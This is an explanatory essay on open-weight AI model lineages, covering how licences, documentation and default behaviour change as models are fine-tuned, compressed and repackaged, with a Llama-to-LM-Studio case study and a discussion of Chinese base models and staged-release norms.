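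Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and the likeness faded over generations. But on average, two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If changes were random, the two children should differ more from each other than from the parent, so they must be changing in similar ways. Shared software could explain some of this, because many fine-tuning programs fill in a model's description automatically. The method also compares descriptions, not the networks themselves, so it cannot show how much of the parent's design or behaviour survived.

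Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, or about 48,000, and the same licence in the other 85%. The 85% figure may overstate how often restrictive licences are kept, because Apache 2.0 and MIT make up more than 60% of all the licences that developers report, and the maker of a child model has little reason to replace a licence that already allows almost everything. When they ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of the changes went in the same direction, typically from restrictive licences such as Meta's Llama licence or Google's Gemma licence to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, or to ones that require people to share their modifications.

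Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted towards English. Their model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and risks, were shorter too. The parent's card was on average about 5,000 characters longer than the child's, or roughly twice as long. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Almost every model in a family still had a card, compared with 67% of all models on the site.

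### Licences by lineage, by download and in applications

Longpre and colleagues weighted models by downloads instead. They counted at most one download per user per day. In most of their analysis, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading those automatically. They report that licences with acceptable-use policies have largely replaced open-use licences.

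Their own figures support this only in part. Licences with acceptable-use policies hardly existed before 2022, so they have become more common since. But these licences' share of downloads fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and was the same in 2025. The restrictions that grew more recently were attribution requirements and "gates", which make people accept conditions or share their details before downloading a model. Each still applied to only a few per cent of downloads. The share of downloads with no documented licence rose from 17.3% up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025.

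Model families can drift towards permissive licences even while restrictive licences gain downloads. Suppose a model with a restrictive licence gets 1 million downloads and has 100 children with 1,000 downloads each. If 15 of the children switch to a permissive licence, a study of lineages will record 15 changes, all towards fewer restrictions. But 98.6% of the downloads (1,085,000 out of 1,100,000) will still be of models with the restrictive licence, because the base model accounts for most of them.

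In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced model licences into software. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for 9,112 popular models. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked for about 11,000 code patterns that load or run one. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. Of the links from models with use-restricting licences, only 0.4% led to a project with the same type of licence, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 91.9% for permissive ones. In 35.5% of all links from models to applications, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones.

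These figures don't prove that thousands of programmers broke the law, because a project may carry an MIT licence for its own code and download the model separately when it starts, without passing on the weights. Jewitt and colleagues also say they aren't offering a definitive legal interpretation. Still, a person who finds such a project on GitHub will often see no sign of the model developer's rules. The researchers' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it detected, which suggests that most of the programmers could have complied fairly easily and either didn't know about the terms or didn't care.

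### From Llama to a desktop application

One well-known lineage begins with Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters that Meta published in July 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made by fine-tuning Meta's model on text from DeepSeek's much larger model, R1. Volunteers then compressed the result from about 16 gigabytes to about 5 by storing each parameter in roughly four bits instead of 16. Users of LM Studio, a free desktop program, can download the compressed copy and chat with it offline.

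| Trait | DeepSeek's fine-tuned model | Compressed copy | LM Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Meta's | Meta's, with less precise parameters | Runs the same network |
| Tokenizer (splits text into pieces the network can read) | Meta's, slightly changed | DeepSeek's version in a new file format | The same |
| Default behaviour | New: works through a problem step by step before answering | Much the same, perhaps slightly less accurate | Users can add their own instructions |
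| Licence terms | DeepSeek's MIT label, with a note about the Llama licence | The same terms still apply | The program has its own terms; the model's do not change |
| Documentation | DeepSeek's description and test results | A short summary and a link to DeepSeek's page | A brief catalogue entry |

Meta's architecture survived every step almost unchanged, but little of its policy did. Meta trains its chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but DeepSeek started from the base model, which lacked that training. The Llama licence also requires the name of any derivative to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek put the word near the end, and Meta is not known to have objected. DeepSeek's model card mentions the original licence, but anyone who looks only at the MIT label will think they can use the model for anything.

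### Control over use and influence over design

This lineage fits the hypothesis that open release reduces a developer's control over use while extending its influence over design. However, the influence over design is close to automatic. A fine-tuned or compressed model has its parent's architecture because the parent's weights would not work in a different network. Derivatives therefore show that people find a model useful, but not that they would have chosen its design themselves.

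Models that other labs train from scratch are a better test of influence, since those labs can choose any design. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the design of Llama, and the Chinese company Moonshot later modelled its Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Neither company needed the earlier lab's weights to do this, but published weights and code let engineers check that a design works and reuse the software that runs it. Other labs also kept borrowing from Llama after Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first Llama paper, left Meta in 2023 to co-found the French company Mistral.

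Designs can spread without open weights. Google's transformer spread through a paper and some code, and competitors adopted OpenAI's API format although OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 on its own servers. It is therefore safer to say that publishing weights makes a design easier to adopt than to say that it causes the design to spread. The other half of the hypothesis has stronger support. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor their use or withdraw them, and the licence studies show that written rules often disappear as well.

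A developer's influence over default behaviour falls between the two. Many people never change the settings of a model they download, so the original developer's choices can reach a large audience. But others can reverse those choices, including safety measures. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

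### Outside scrutiny

Supporters of openness answer that outsiders can also help make a model safer. With the weights, they can look for flaws, check a developer's claims and study how the network works internally, which an API seldom allows. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, cite DeepSeek's R1 as a model whose release made independent safety research possible. Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines to search for weaknesses in their software, without sending secret code to another company.

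*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access would mainly move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. People can copy weights instantly, as they can encryption software but not the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The paper therefore recommends controls on computer hardware, with protections for civil liberties. Its argument is strongest when somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model. Volunteers copied GPT-2 within months but had not matched GPT-3 after almost two years, so withholding a model sometimes delays public equivalents. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models were only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that the delay may now be shorter.

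Scrutiny of an open model also does less good if nobody acts on the findings. Each company that built on the model has to adopt any correction itself, and some may never hear of it. Outsiders have less information to work with than they once did. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

The practice of publishing model cards has spread widely, but many cards no longer serve their purpose. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the cards in 2019, when Mitchell worked at Google. She later joined Hugging Face, where more than a million models now have one. Many are so brief, or so obviously auto-generated, that a reader learns little about the model's risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes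 adding normative and legal layers, with the caveat that these need technical detection of misuse and real enforcement to work.

### Chinese base models

Longpre and colleagues found that three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together had 40% to 60% of open model downloads before late 2022. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Most of the Chinese share came from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. Unaffiliated users, with 33.8%, and international or online groups, with 23.8%, both had larger shares than either country.

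It is also hard to decide whose model a download represents. The most popular uploader that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community associated with LM Studio that repackages other people's models. Counting downloads by uploader credits DeepSeek's version of Llama to China and the compressed copy to the LM Studio community, while counting them by the base model's developer credits both to Meta. Longpre and colleagues use both methods in different parts of their study and consider each valid.

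For most purposes, the second method identifies the early developers better. The people who train a base model choose its architecture and most of its training data, and their successors can't change either cheaply. By that standard, engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek are now early developers for a large part of the world's AI software, even though they began years after OpenAI and borrowed some of their designs from Meta. The repackagers still have some influence, because they decide which models are easy to install and how much of the original documentation users see.

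Chinese developers have also begun to set norms for release. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can add safeguards to a model after it has been downloaded. Z.AI says it followed a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

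OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages seven years earlier, and some evidence connects that release to Z.AI's decision. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite Solaiman's gradient of release, which describes staged release and discusses GPT-2. Z.AI may also have had practical reasons for caution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they restricted their hacking tools. Whatever its reasons, Z.AI kept control of the model while the partners looked for problems.
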